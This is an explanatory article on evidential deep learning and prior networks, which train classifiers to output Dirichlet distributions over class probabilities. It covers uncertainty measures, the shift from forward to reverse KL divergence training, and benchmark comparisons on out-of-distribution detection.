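# Evidential Deep Learning and Prior Networks: Training a Neural Network to Estimate Its Own Uncertainty

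## What it means to predict a distribution over class probabilities

Evidential deep learning and prior networks are two closely related ways of training a neural network to estimate the uncertainty of its own predictions. Most of the work concerns classification, in which a network assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. An ordinary classifier outputs one list of K class probabilities, whereas an evidential or prior network outputs a probability distribution over such lists. It does so in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through one network. Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced the prior network in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. According to the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), the name "evidential deep learning" comes from a 2018 paper by Sensoy and colleagues.

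Predicting a distribution over class probabilities is meant to distinguish two situations that call for different responses. An input may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, in which case more training examples will not resolve the ambiguity. If the input is instead unlike anything in the training data, it makes sense to collect data of that kind, as Malinin and Gales point out.

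An ordinary classifier has trouble with this distinction because of the form of its output. Its last layer produces K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. Suppose such a network, with three classes, outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The training set may have held thousands of similar inputs with labels spread evenly across the classes, or it may have held no similar inputs. The output is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can tell them apart.

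In practice, a softmax classifier often gives one class a high probability on an unfamiliar input, rather than a flat output that spreads probability evenly across the classes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketched a two-class problem in which a point far outside the training data receives probability 1 for one class because the fitted function keeps rising. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the average probability of the predicted class was 91%. Several groups have trained networks to give flatter outputs on unfamiliar inputs. This corrects the overconfidence, but a flat output can still mean either that the classes overlap or that the input is unlike the training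 data. Malinin and Gales showed this with three artificial classes drawn from bell-shaped clusters. When the clusters were well apart, predictions were flat only at the borders between classes and away from the data. When the clusters overlapped, predictions were flat in the middle of the data as well as far outside it.

### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

The probability simplex is the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For three classes it is a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one class. The centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A softmax classifier picks one point in the triangle for each input. A second-order distribution spreads probability over the whole triangle, and can be narrow or wide around the same point.

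The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has K positive concentration parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at a point p of the simplex is

Dir(p; α) = [Γ(S) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K))] · p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K−1), with S = α₁ + … + α_K

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole n. The mean of the k-th probability is p̄ₖ = αₖ / S, where S is the sum of the alphas, so the mean depends only on the proportions of the alphas. The variance of the k-th probability is p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1), so for a given mean, a larger S makes the distribution narrower, and S is called the precision. When every alpha equals 1, the density is constant over the simplex.

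The alphas can naturally be read as counts. If a statistician starts from Dir(α) and then observes nₖ labels of each class k, Bayes' rule gives Dir(α + n), another Dirichlet. For example, 33 labels of each class turn the flat Dir(1, 1, 1) into Dir(34, 34, 34). Evidential networks similarly output a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class and set αₖ = eₖ + 1, a convention that *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) connects to subjective logic, a formal theory of opinions. But a network doesn't count labels to get its alphas; it computes them from the input, using weights trained with a loss function. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) cautions that reading the concentration as calibrated uncertainty requires a separate statistical justification.

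The choice of loss function matters so much because the standard cross-entropy loss does not determine S. If a network sets αₖ = exp(zₖ), the mean of its Dirichlet is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is exactly the softmax. Malinin and Gales concluded that any softmax classifier can be seen as predicting the mean of a Dirichlet. But adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every alpha, and therefore S, by exp(c) without changing the ratios between the alphas. Cross-entropy depends only on those ratios. For example, adding 3.53 to each of three logits of zero turns Dir(1, 1, 1) into Dir(34, 34, 34) without changing the loss. The value of S after training is therefore an accident of initialisation and optimisation, and making it meaningful requires a different loss.

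### Kinds of uncertainty

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or overlap between classes, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should shrink it. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of someone who knows the true class probabilities for an input exactly and so has no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities are spread over several classes. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input differs from the training data.

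Malinin and Gales treat distributional uncertainty as a thing of its own. They write the prediction for an input x, given training data D, as an average over both the class probabilities p and the network's weights w:

P(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | p) · f(p | x, w) · q(w | D) dp dw

The factor P(y | p) represents data uncertainty, f(p | x, w) represents distributional uncertainty, and q(w | D) represents model uncertainty, the doubt about which weights are right. The last factor is intractable for a large network, so these methods replace it with one trained set of weights. This makes prediction possible in a single forward pass. But as Ulmer and colleagues note, doubt about the weights can then no longer be estimated in the usual way, so the width of the Dirichlet has to be used instead.

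In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) instead classify a shift between training and test data as epistemic uncertainty, along with the effects of limited data, unstable training and a badly chosen family of models. The "irreducible" part of uncertainty isn't fixed either. *JUCAL* points out that measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce data uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues add that a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details, whereas in standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay is random under any model.

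Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict sharply. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of a class to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the candidate models, but close to zero if it reflects how many candidates remain. If it means distance from the training data, the example does not contain enough information to determine it. They found the same problem with aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data will leave some error however much data arrives. One school calls that error aleatoric, while another calls it epistemic because a better family of models would remove it.

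### Measures of uncertainty for a Dirichlet

Five quantities recur in the literature, and all of them can be computed directly from the alphas, without sampling. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ.

Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty in the class label:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

It runs from 0 to ln K and depends on the mean alone, so it inherits the blindness of the softmax. Expected entropy is what one gets by drawing a probability list from the Dirichlet, computing its entropy, and averaging over all draws. It is the customary measure of data uncertainty:

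E[H(p)] = Σₖ (αₖ / S) · [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

Mutual information is the difference between the two, H(p̄) − E[H(p)]. It measures how much one label for this input would reveal, on average, about the class probabilities. A narrow Dirichlet has little left to reveal. Malinin and Gales use it for distributional uncertainty, and also use the differential entropy, which is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself:

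h(α) = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) + (S − K) ψ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ψ(αₖ)

Differential entropy can be negative. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and falls as the density becomes more concentrated. Vacuity is K / S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

Three distributions over three classes show how these behave: the flat Dir(1, 1, 1), the flat distribution updated with 33 labels of each class, and the flat distribution updated with 99 labels of a single class.

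| | Dir(1, 1, 1) | Dir(34, 34, 34) | Dir(100, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.980, 0.010, 0.010) |
| Predictive entropy | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.110 |
| Expected entropy | 0.833 | 1.089 | 0.102 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Differential entropy | −0.69 | −3.45 | −7.25 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The flat case, Dir(1, 1, 1), can be checked by hand because differences of ψ at whole numbers reduce to sums of fractions. The expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, and the mutual information is ln 3 − 0.833 = 0.265. The mutual information of Dir(34, 34, 34) is about 27 times smaller, but a softmax output cannot distinguish the two cases because they have the same mean and therefore the same predictive entropy.

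With no evidence, the expected entropy in the table is still 0.833, about three quarters of the total, although nobody has yet observed any class overlap. The true probabilities might lie in a corner of the triangle, in which case there is no data uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that expected entropy is only an estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and can be a poor one. Differential entropy differs between the last two columns, even though S is 102 in both, because a Dirichlet near a corner is less spread out than an equally precise one at the centre. Differential entropy therefore also reflects some data uncertainty, while vacuity does not.

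### KL divergence and its two directions

Many of the training objectives compare the network's Dirichlet with a target Dirichlet, and the most common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The familiar quantities above are special cases. Cross-entropy on a labelled example is the KL divergence from the label, seen as a distribution with all its weight on one class, to the prediction. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from a list drawn from the Dirichlet to the mean list.

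KL divergence is not symmetric, because the average runs over P only. Forward KL puts the target first, KL(target ‖ model), and reverse KL puts the model first. If the target is the flat Dir(1, 1, 1) and the network outputs Dir(34, 34, 34), forward KL is 36.0 nats and reverse KL is 2.76. Forward KL averages over points drawn from the flat target, most of which lie well away from the centre, where the model's density is close to zero and so the logarithm of the ratio is large. Reverse KL averages over points near the centre, where the model's density is at most about 42 times the target's.

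Forward KL penalises a model for assigning little probability where the target has a lot, and reverse KL penalises it for assigning probability where the target has little. If the target has two separate peaks and the model can form only one, minimising forward KL tends to spread the model's peak across both, while minimising reverse KL tends to place it on one of them.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

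Evidential methods compete with two older techniques that need several predictions per input. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks independently, five by default, and averages their class probabilities. Every member trains on the full dataset; random starting weights and a random order of examples are enough to make the members differ. Giving each member its own resampled dataset, a standard technique with decision trees, made the results worse. Each member's prediction is a point on the simplex, so an ensemble produces several points per input. The ensemble's mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is high when the points are widely spread. The method is simple but multiplies the computation needed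 for training and prediction by the number of members.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout produces a cloud of predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off units at random, and practitioners normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network T times, and take the average and spread of the T outputs. They derived this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible weights. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, but it requires T forward passes per input.

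With either technique, one can only hope that the cloud of predictions spreads out away from the training data. Malinin and Gales argue that this is hard to guarantee in networks with tens of millions of weights, and that a network which outputs a Dirichlet can instead learn the desired spread directly. Ulmer and colleagues give an example using measurements of three species of iris. For a test point roughly equidistant from all three clusters, the predictions of a 50-member ensemble and of 50 dropout passes leaned towards two of the species, while an evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet. This is weak evidence because it is a single point in a tiny dataset, chosen to explain the idea.

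### Tests and metrics

Nobody can look up the correct uncertainty for a photograph, so researchers test uncertainty estimates indirectly. In misclassification detection, they check whether a classifier's uncertainty is higher on the test inputs it gets wrong. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, they mix test inputs from the training source with inputs from a different source, such as MNIST digits with handwritten characters from Omniglot, and check whether uncertainty is higher on the inputs from the different source. Recent benchmarks refine both tests. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compare many methods in *probly*, a software package, using selective prediction. The classifier may abstain on its most uncertain inputs, and they measure its accuracy on the rest as the share of abstentions varies. They also separate "near" OOD datasets, which resemble the training images, from "far"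 ones.

Both detection tasks use one number to separate two groups, and the standard measure of how well it does so is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged examples that are positive against the share of positives that are flagged. Its chance level is the positive group's share of the data, so it is stricter when positives are rare. On MNIST, the plain softmax probability detected errors with an AUROC of 97%, but the AUPR with errors as the positive group was 48%. This is still far above the chance level of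 1.7%, the share of predictions that were wrong.

Entropy becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when the familiar ones are ambiguous. In the 2018 experiments of Malinin and Gales, the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions separated Omniglot characters from digits with an AUROC of 98.8%. When they added heavy noise to the inputs in both training and testing, which made the digits ambiguous, the AUROC fell to 58.4%. The AUROC for mutual information from MC dropout fell less, from 99.3% to 79.1%.

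AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every S by ten leaves the AUROC of vacuity unchanged, so a good result does not show that the amount of evidence is right. Calibration does test magnitudes, but those of the class probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. They found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate on a 100-class image dataset, while an old five-layer design was well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer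 families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. For a Dirichlet network, calibration concerns only the mean αₖ / S, so Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(34, 34, 34) receive the same calibration score on any input because their means are equal.

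## Prior networks and the change from forward to reverse KL divergence

Cross-entropy leaves the precision S of a Dirichlet undetermined, so a network needs some other signal to learn it. In 2018, Malinin and Gales chose a target Dirichlet for every training input and trained their prior network to match it by minimizing the forward KL divergence. A year later they concluded that forward KL was the wrong direction and switched to reverse KL, which swaps the two arguments of the formula. The change roughly halved the error rate on one standard image dataset, for reasons that can be worked out by hand.

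### The 2018 proposal

A prior network should output a Dirichlet of one of three shapes. For a clear input, it should be narrow and sit in one corner of the simplex. For an input where classes overlap, it should be just as narrow but sit in the interior, at the point that gives the true class probabilities. For an unfamiliar input, it should be flat. Ordinary training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so Malinin and Gales added a second dataset of stand-ins, the OOD training set. The loss has one term for each dataset:

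L = E_in[KL(Dir(t) ‖ Dir(α))] + E_out[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α))]

Here α is the network's output, t is the target for a labelled input, and E_in and E_out are averages over the two datasets. The flat target follows the principle of insufficient reason: without grounds for preferring one list of class probabilities to another, treat them all as equally likely. The KL divergence between two Dirichlets has a closed form, so training requires no sampling. With T for the sum of the target parameters,

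KL(Dir(t) ‖ Dir(α)) = ln Γ(T) − ln Γ(S) + Σₖ [ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(tₖ)] + Σₖ (tₖ − αₖ) [ψ(tₖ) − ψ(T)]

For labelled inputs, Malinin and Gales set the target precision T by hand, at 1,000 or 100 depending on the dataset. A target whose mean put all its weight on the correct class would be an infinitely narrow spike, which is hard to learn, so they gave each wrong class a small mean probability ε and the correct class the remaining 1 − (K − 1)ε. On the harder datasets they also added a cross-entropy loss.

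Each labelled input has a single label, and its target Dirichlet is concentrated near that label's corner of the simplex. The network can therefore learn the narrow, central Dirichlet intended for ambiguous inputs only from similar inputs with conflicting labels, and whether it does depends on the loss.

### First results

The OOD training set varied with the task. For MNIST digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images with factor analysis, a simple statistical model that turns 50 random numbers into an image. They increased the variance of those numbers to push the images towards the edge of the region that real digits occupy. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, they used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes.

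They then tested OOD detection on Omniglot characters, SVHN (photographed house numbers), LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms), TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and CIFAR-100 images held out from training. The table gives each method's AUROC in per cent, using the uncertainty measure that worked best for that method.

| Classifier and OOD test set | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
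| MNIST, Omniglot | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, held-out CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 95.8 |

The prior network had the best result in every row, but it was also the only one of the three methods trained on images labelled as unfamiliar. Its advantage is easiest to explain in the last row, where the test images come from the same dataset as the OOD training images.

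The prior network's gains in detecting the classifier's own mistakes were smaller. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 92.2%, against 92.5% for dropout, but its AUPR was higher, at 52.7% against 48.4%. It also misclassified slightly more images, 8.5% against 8.0%. The probability of the predicted class was the best measure for detecting errors, which makes sense because it is the most directly tied to the prediction.

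A further test used handwritten digits from the SEMEION dataset, which differ from MNIST mainly in having no blank margin. The prior network separated them from MNIST with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 95.4% for dropout. A flat Dirichlet therefore marks an image as coming from a different source even when it shows one of the ten digits the network was trained on, a warning that some users would want and others would find a nuisance.

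On the noisy digits, where the other two methods had done much worse than on clean ones, the prior network's AUROC with differential entropy as the score fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%. Strangely, with mutual information it was 22.3%, far below chance, because the noisy digits usually received *higher* mutual information than the Omniglot characters, even though they made up the network's own training data. Malinin and Gales concluded that differential entropy was the better measure for OOD detection. Their later analysis of the loss suggests why mutual information failed.

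### Forward KL and conflicting labels

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, worked out where the loss has its minimum when labels conflict. Their simpler target has a concentration of β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where β is the target strength, typically 100.

Suppose that many training inputs look like x, and that a share π_c of them carry label c. Write T_c for the target density for label c and M for the density that the network outputs at x. The average forward-KL loss at x is then

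Σ_c π_c KL(T_c ‖ M)

= Σ_c π_c ∫ T_c ln T_c dp − Σ_c π_c ∫ T_c ln M dp

= constant − ∫ (Σ_c π_c T_c) ln M dp

= KL(Σ_c π_c T_c ‖ M) + constant

The second line splits the logarithm of the ratio. The first resulting term is constant because it does not involve the network. The third line moves the sum inside the integral, because M is the same for every label. The last line adds and subtracts the entropy term of the mixture, which is also constant.

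Training on conflicting labels is therefore equivalent to training on one target, Σ_c π_c T_c. This target is an arithmetic mixture (a weighted sum of densities) with a separate peak in the corner of each class that occurs. A single Dirichlet cannot have peaks near two corners that are both as narrow as the target's. Since forward KL spreads a model over every peak of its target, the best fit must cover all of these corners. A Dirichlet can do this only if its concentration parameters fall below 1, which makes the density rise towards the corners and edges and stay low in the middle. Malinin and Gales describe this as inverting the Dirichlet, and the precision falls sharply as a result.

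### Reverse KL

Putting the network's density first changes the outcome:

Σ_c π_c KL(M ‖ T_c)

= ∫ M ln M dp − ∫ M (Σ_c π_c ln T_c) dp

= ∫ M [ln M − ln ∏_c T_c^(π_c)] dp

= KL(M ‖ Dir(t̄)) + constant, with t̄ = Σ_c π_c t^(c)

The expected reverse KL divergence averages the logarithms of the targets instead of the targets themselves. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product of powers, so the third line contains a geometric mixture. Each target density is proportional to a product of powers of the class probabilities, p₁^(t₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(t_K−1). Raising these products to the powers π_c and multiplying them gives a product of the same form, whose exponents are weighted averages of the original exponents. The mixture is therefore proportional to a Dirichlet density whose parameters t̄ are the weighted averages of the target parameters, and the network can match this Dirichlet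 exactly.

The two losses lead to the same Dirichlet when every input like x has the same label, because there is then only one target, but to different ones when labels conflict. Malinin and Gales add that forward KL, which causes trouble when only labels are available, is still a sensible choice if one has the correct Dirichlet for each input or samples of class probabilities drawn from it.

### A 60/40 example

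Take two classes, a target strength of 100, and an input for which 60% of the labels are class 1 and 40% are class 2. The targets are Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101). For reverse KL, averaging the parameters gives

t̄ = 0.6 · (101, 1) + 0.4 · (1, 101) = (61, 41)

The minimum is Dir(61, 41), a narrow peak with mean 0.598 for class 1.

For forward KL, one differentiates the loss with respect to α₁ and α₂. At the minimum, the average of ln pₖ under the network's Dirichlet, which is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S), must equal its average under the mixture. Under Dir(101, 1), the average of ln p₁ is ψ(101) − ψ(102) = −1/101. The average of ln p₂ is ψ(1) − ψ(102) = −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/101) = −5.197. The other target gives the same two values with the classes exchanged, so the conditions are

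ψ(α₁) − ψ(S) = 0.6 · (−0.0099) + 0.4 · (−5.197) = −2.085

ψ(α₂) − ψ(S) = 0.6 · (−5.197) + 0.4 · (−0.0099) = −3.122

The numerical solution is about Dir(0.239, 0.194). As a check, ψ(0.239) − ψ(0.433) is −2.09 and ψ(0.194) − ψ(0.433) is −3.11, which match the required values up to rounding. About 40% of this distribution lies where one class has a probability above 0.99. The next table compares the two solutions with the flat Dirichlet used as the target for OOD inputs.

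| | Reverse KL, Dir(61, 41) | Forward KL, Dir(0.239, 0.194) | OOD target, Dir(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for class 1 | 0.598 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Precision S | 102 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Expected entropy | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Differential entropy | −1.61 | −1.93 | 0 |

The true entropy of a 60/40 label is 0.673 nats. Reverse KL assigns almost all of that to data uncertainty, as it should. Forward KL assigns about two thirds of the total to mutual information. By this measure, an ambiguous input that the training data covers well appears more unfamiliar than an out-of-distribution input with a flat Dirichlet. The ambiguous input's Dirichlet still has lower differential entropy than the flat one, because its density is concentrated at the corners.

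This matches the noisy-digit test, in which mutual information ranked the inputs backwards and differential entropy ranked them correctly. The 2018 targets differed slightly, so the numbers do not apply exactly, but the mixture with a peak in each corner arises in the same way.

Forward KL also distorts the mean. Minimizing it matches averages of ln pₖ, whereas the class prediction depends on averages of pₖ. Here, this moves the predicted probability of class 1 from 0.6 towards an even split. Class 1 still has the highest probability, but a smaller error in an imperfectly trained network could now change the prediction.

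### Two forces on the precision

The reverse-KL loss is the sum of a cross-entropy and a negative entropy, and the two push S in opposite directions. Writing out KL(M ‖ Dir(t̄)) and dropping constants gives

β Σₖ πₖ [ψ(S) − ψ(αₖ)] − h(α)

where h is the differential entropy. For arguments that are not too small, ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x). With this approximation, the cross-entropy part becomes

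β Σₖ πₖ [−ln p̄ₖ + (1 − p̄ₖ) / (2αₖ)]

The term −ln p̄ₖ is the ordinary cross-entropy, which fits the mean and does not depend on the precision S. The other term shrinks as the alphas grow, so on its own it would increase S without limit. The entropy part limits this increase because it is smallest for a flat Dirichlet. Once the mean matches the label shares, a term of about β(K − 1)/(2S) pushes S up and a term of about (K − 1)/2 · ln S pushes it down. The two balance near S = β, and the exact minimum is at S = β + K, which is 100 + 2 = 102 in the 60/40 example.

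For OOD training inputs, Malinin and Gales set β to 0. The cross-entropy part then disappears, leaving only the entropy part, which has its minimum at the flat Dirichlet. They also note that the digamma expression, without the factor β, appears in the parallel work of Sensoy and colleagues on evidential deep learning.

The same averaging of parameters applies to an input that could have come from either dataset. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the training data and the OOD training data at x, and let γ be the weight on the OOD part of the loss. The minimum is then at

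αₖ = 1 + ρβπₖ and S = K + ρβ, with ρ = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + γ p_out(x)]

Malinin and Gales describe this as interpolation at the border between the two regions, with γ controlling its degree. In the evidential notation, where αₖ = eₖ + 1, the evidence for class k is ρβπₖ.

When γ = 1, the factor ρ is the probability a perfect binary classifier would assign to x having come from the in-distribution training set rather than the OOD training set. An ideally trained prior network therefore combines a classifier, which supplies πₖ, with an OOD detector, which supplies ρ, while the strength β only sets the scale.

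Doubling the number of training images without changing their distribution leaves ρ, and therefore the precision S, unchanged. In standard Bayesian inference, by contrast, the Dirichlet's precision grows by one with every observed label. Where both densities are practically zero, the loss does not constrain S, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Tests of the reversed loss

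Malinin and Gales first compared the two losses on three overlapping artificial clusters, with OOD training points in a thin shell around them. The forward-KL network behaved much as expected from the 60/40 example. Its expected entropy was uniform across the data region instead of peaking where the classes overlapped, and its mutual information was higher along the class borders than outside the data. With reverse KL, expected entropy was highest in the overlap, and mutual information was low inside the data and high outside.

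On real images they trained each kind of network five times, this time without auxiliary cross-entropy, and also averaged the five ordinary networks into an ensemble. On MNIST all the error rates were within 0.1 points of one another. On SVHN the error was 5.7% with forward KL, 4.2% with reverse KL and 3.3% for the ensemble. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10, where the error was 14.7% with forward KL, 7.5% with reverse KL, 8.0% for single ordinary networks and 6.6% for the ensemble. The 2018 network had reached 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with the help of cross-entropy, so that auxiliary loss had probably been compensating for the weakness of forward KL. They reported no forward-KL result for CIFAR-100, where the error was 28.1% with reverse KL, 30.4% for single ordinary networks and 26.9% for the ensemble.

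All the OOD detection experiments used mutual information. The CIFAR-10 networks were again trained with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and the CIFAR-100 networks with TinyImageNet. The AUROC values, in per cent, were as follows.

| Classifier and OOD test set | Ensemble of 5 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
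| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL in all three comparisons, though on SVHN the gap was well within the variation between training runs. The important exception is in the last row, where a prior network trained on CIFAR-100 barely did better than chance at identifying CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, while the ensemble, which was trained without OOD images, reached 76.5%.

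Malinin and Gales attributed the failure to the classifier and the OOD training set, not to the loss, and suggested that a set with a better contrast would help. The formula for ρ makes that suggestion plausible. CIFAR-10 images look much more like CIFAR-100 images than like shrunken TinyImageNet images, so a detector trained to separate CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet would place CIFAR-10 on the familiar side. When CIFAR-100 was the OOD training set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the 2018 network had separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 95.8%. The perfect score on LSUN should also be treated with caution, because it may reflect something that the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images have in common, such as traces of resizing. The experiments did not rule this out.

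Malinin and Gales also used the reversed loss to train networks on deliberately manipulated images, so as to make attacks easier to detect.

### Ambiguous inputs and the representation gap

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argued that reverse KL only partly solves the problem of ambiguous inputs. The target strength β is split among the overlapping classes, so no class has a large concentration parameter, and the Dirichlet is wider than for a clear input. OOD inputs also have wide Dirichlets, so they can be hard to tell apart from ambiguous inputs.

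They illustrated this with two Dirichlets of precision 102. The mutual information of Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) is 0.0008, and that of Dir(34, 34, 34) is 0.0097, about twelve times as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference for reverse KL, whose exact minimum for a clear input is Dir(101, 1, 1), with a mutual information of about 0.008. All three values are far below the flat Dirichlet's 0.265, so with three classes an ideally trained network would have no difficulty separating these inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

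The argument is stronger when there are many classes. With 100 classes and β = 100, an input that is ambiguous among all of them has a concentration of 2 for each class, compared with 1 for an OOD input. The mutual information is 0.23 for the ambiguous input and 0.42 for the OOD input. A clear input has a mutual information of 0.21, only slightly lower than the ambiguous input, because the 99 wrong classes each keep a concentration of 1. Its target therefore gives the correct class a mean probability of only 101/200. A larger β would widen the gap between these inputs and OOD inputs, but Nandy and colleagues found that it made the network harder to train.

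At the exact minimum of the reverse-KL loss, the precision S equals β + K for clear and ambiguous inputs alike. In experiments with trained reverse-KL networks, however, misclassified CIFAR-10 images tended to have a lower S than correctly classified ones, and S alone detected errors with an AUROC of 88.7%. In practice, S therefore reflects both how difficult an input is to classify and how unfamiliar it is.

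Nandy and colleagues proposed replacing the flat Dirichlet for OOD inputs with one whose density is concentrated at the corners and edges. Forward KL produces this shape by accident for ambiguous inputs, but they reserve it for unfamiliar ones. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for example, has a mutual information of 0.84, more than three times that of the flat Dirichlet. They call the resulting distance between the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs the representation gap.

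Simply setting the reverse-KL target for OOD inputs to 0.1 per class does not work well, because the cross-entropy and entropy terms no longer hold the alphas in check. When they tried it on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against TinyImageNet fell from 83.8% to 80.4%. They dropped the KL divergence between Dirichlets altogether and controlled mean and precision separately. With αₖ = exp(zₖ) and σ for the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the losses are

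training input: −ln p̄_y − (λ_in / K) Σₖ σ(zₖ)

OOD training input: −(1/K) Σₖ ln p̄ₖ − (λ_out / K) Σₖ σ(zₖ)

The first term in each line fits the mean to the correct label for training inputs and to a uniform distribution for OOD inputs. The second term controls the size of the logits. A positive λ_in raises them on training inputs, while a negative λ_out lowers them on OOD inputs, which pushes the alphas below 1. Because the sigmoid has an upper limit, the second term cannot grow large enough to outweigh the classification loss.

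Differential entropy becomes unusable as an OOD score for such a network because confident and OOD outputs are both highly concentrated. On TinyImageNet its AUROC was 6.0%, meaning that it ranked about 94% of pairs of in-distribution and OOD inputs in the wrong order. Mutual information works well.

### The Dirichlet or the extra data?

Nandy and colleagues also compared prior networks with simpler methods that use the same OOD images. One was outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich), which trains an ordinary softmax classifier to give flat class probabilities on OOD images. It uses no Dirichlet, and its loss is the loss above with λ_in and λ_out both set to 0. Another was a binary classifier that only learns to distinguish in-distribution training images from OOD ones.

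The CIFAR-10 classifiers used CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set, and the CIFAR-100 classifiers used CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet images, both in per cent.

| Method (uncertainty measure) | Uses OOD images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 classifier | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (entropy) | no | 94.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 |
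| Ensemble of 3 (mutual information) | no | 94.0 | 87.8 | 69.6 |
| Outlier exposure (entropy) | yes | 94.2 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
| Binary classifier (its probability) | yes | – | 99.0 | 84.8 |
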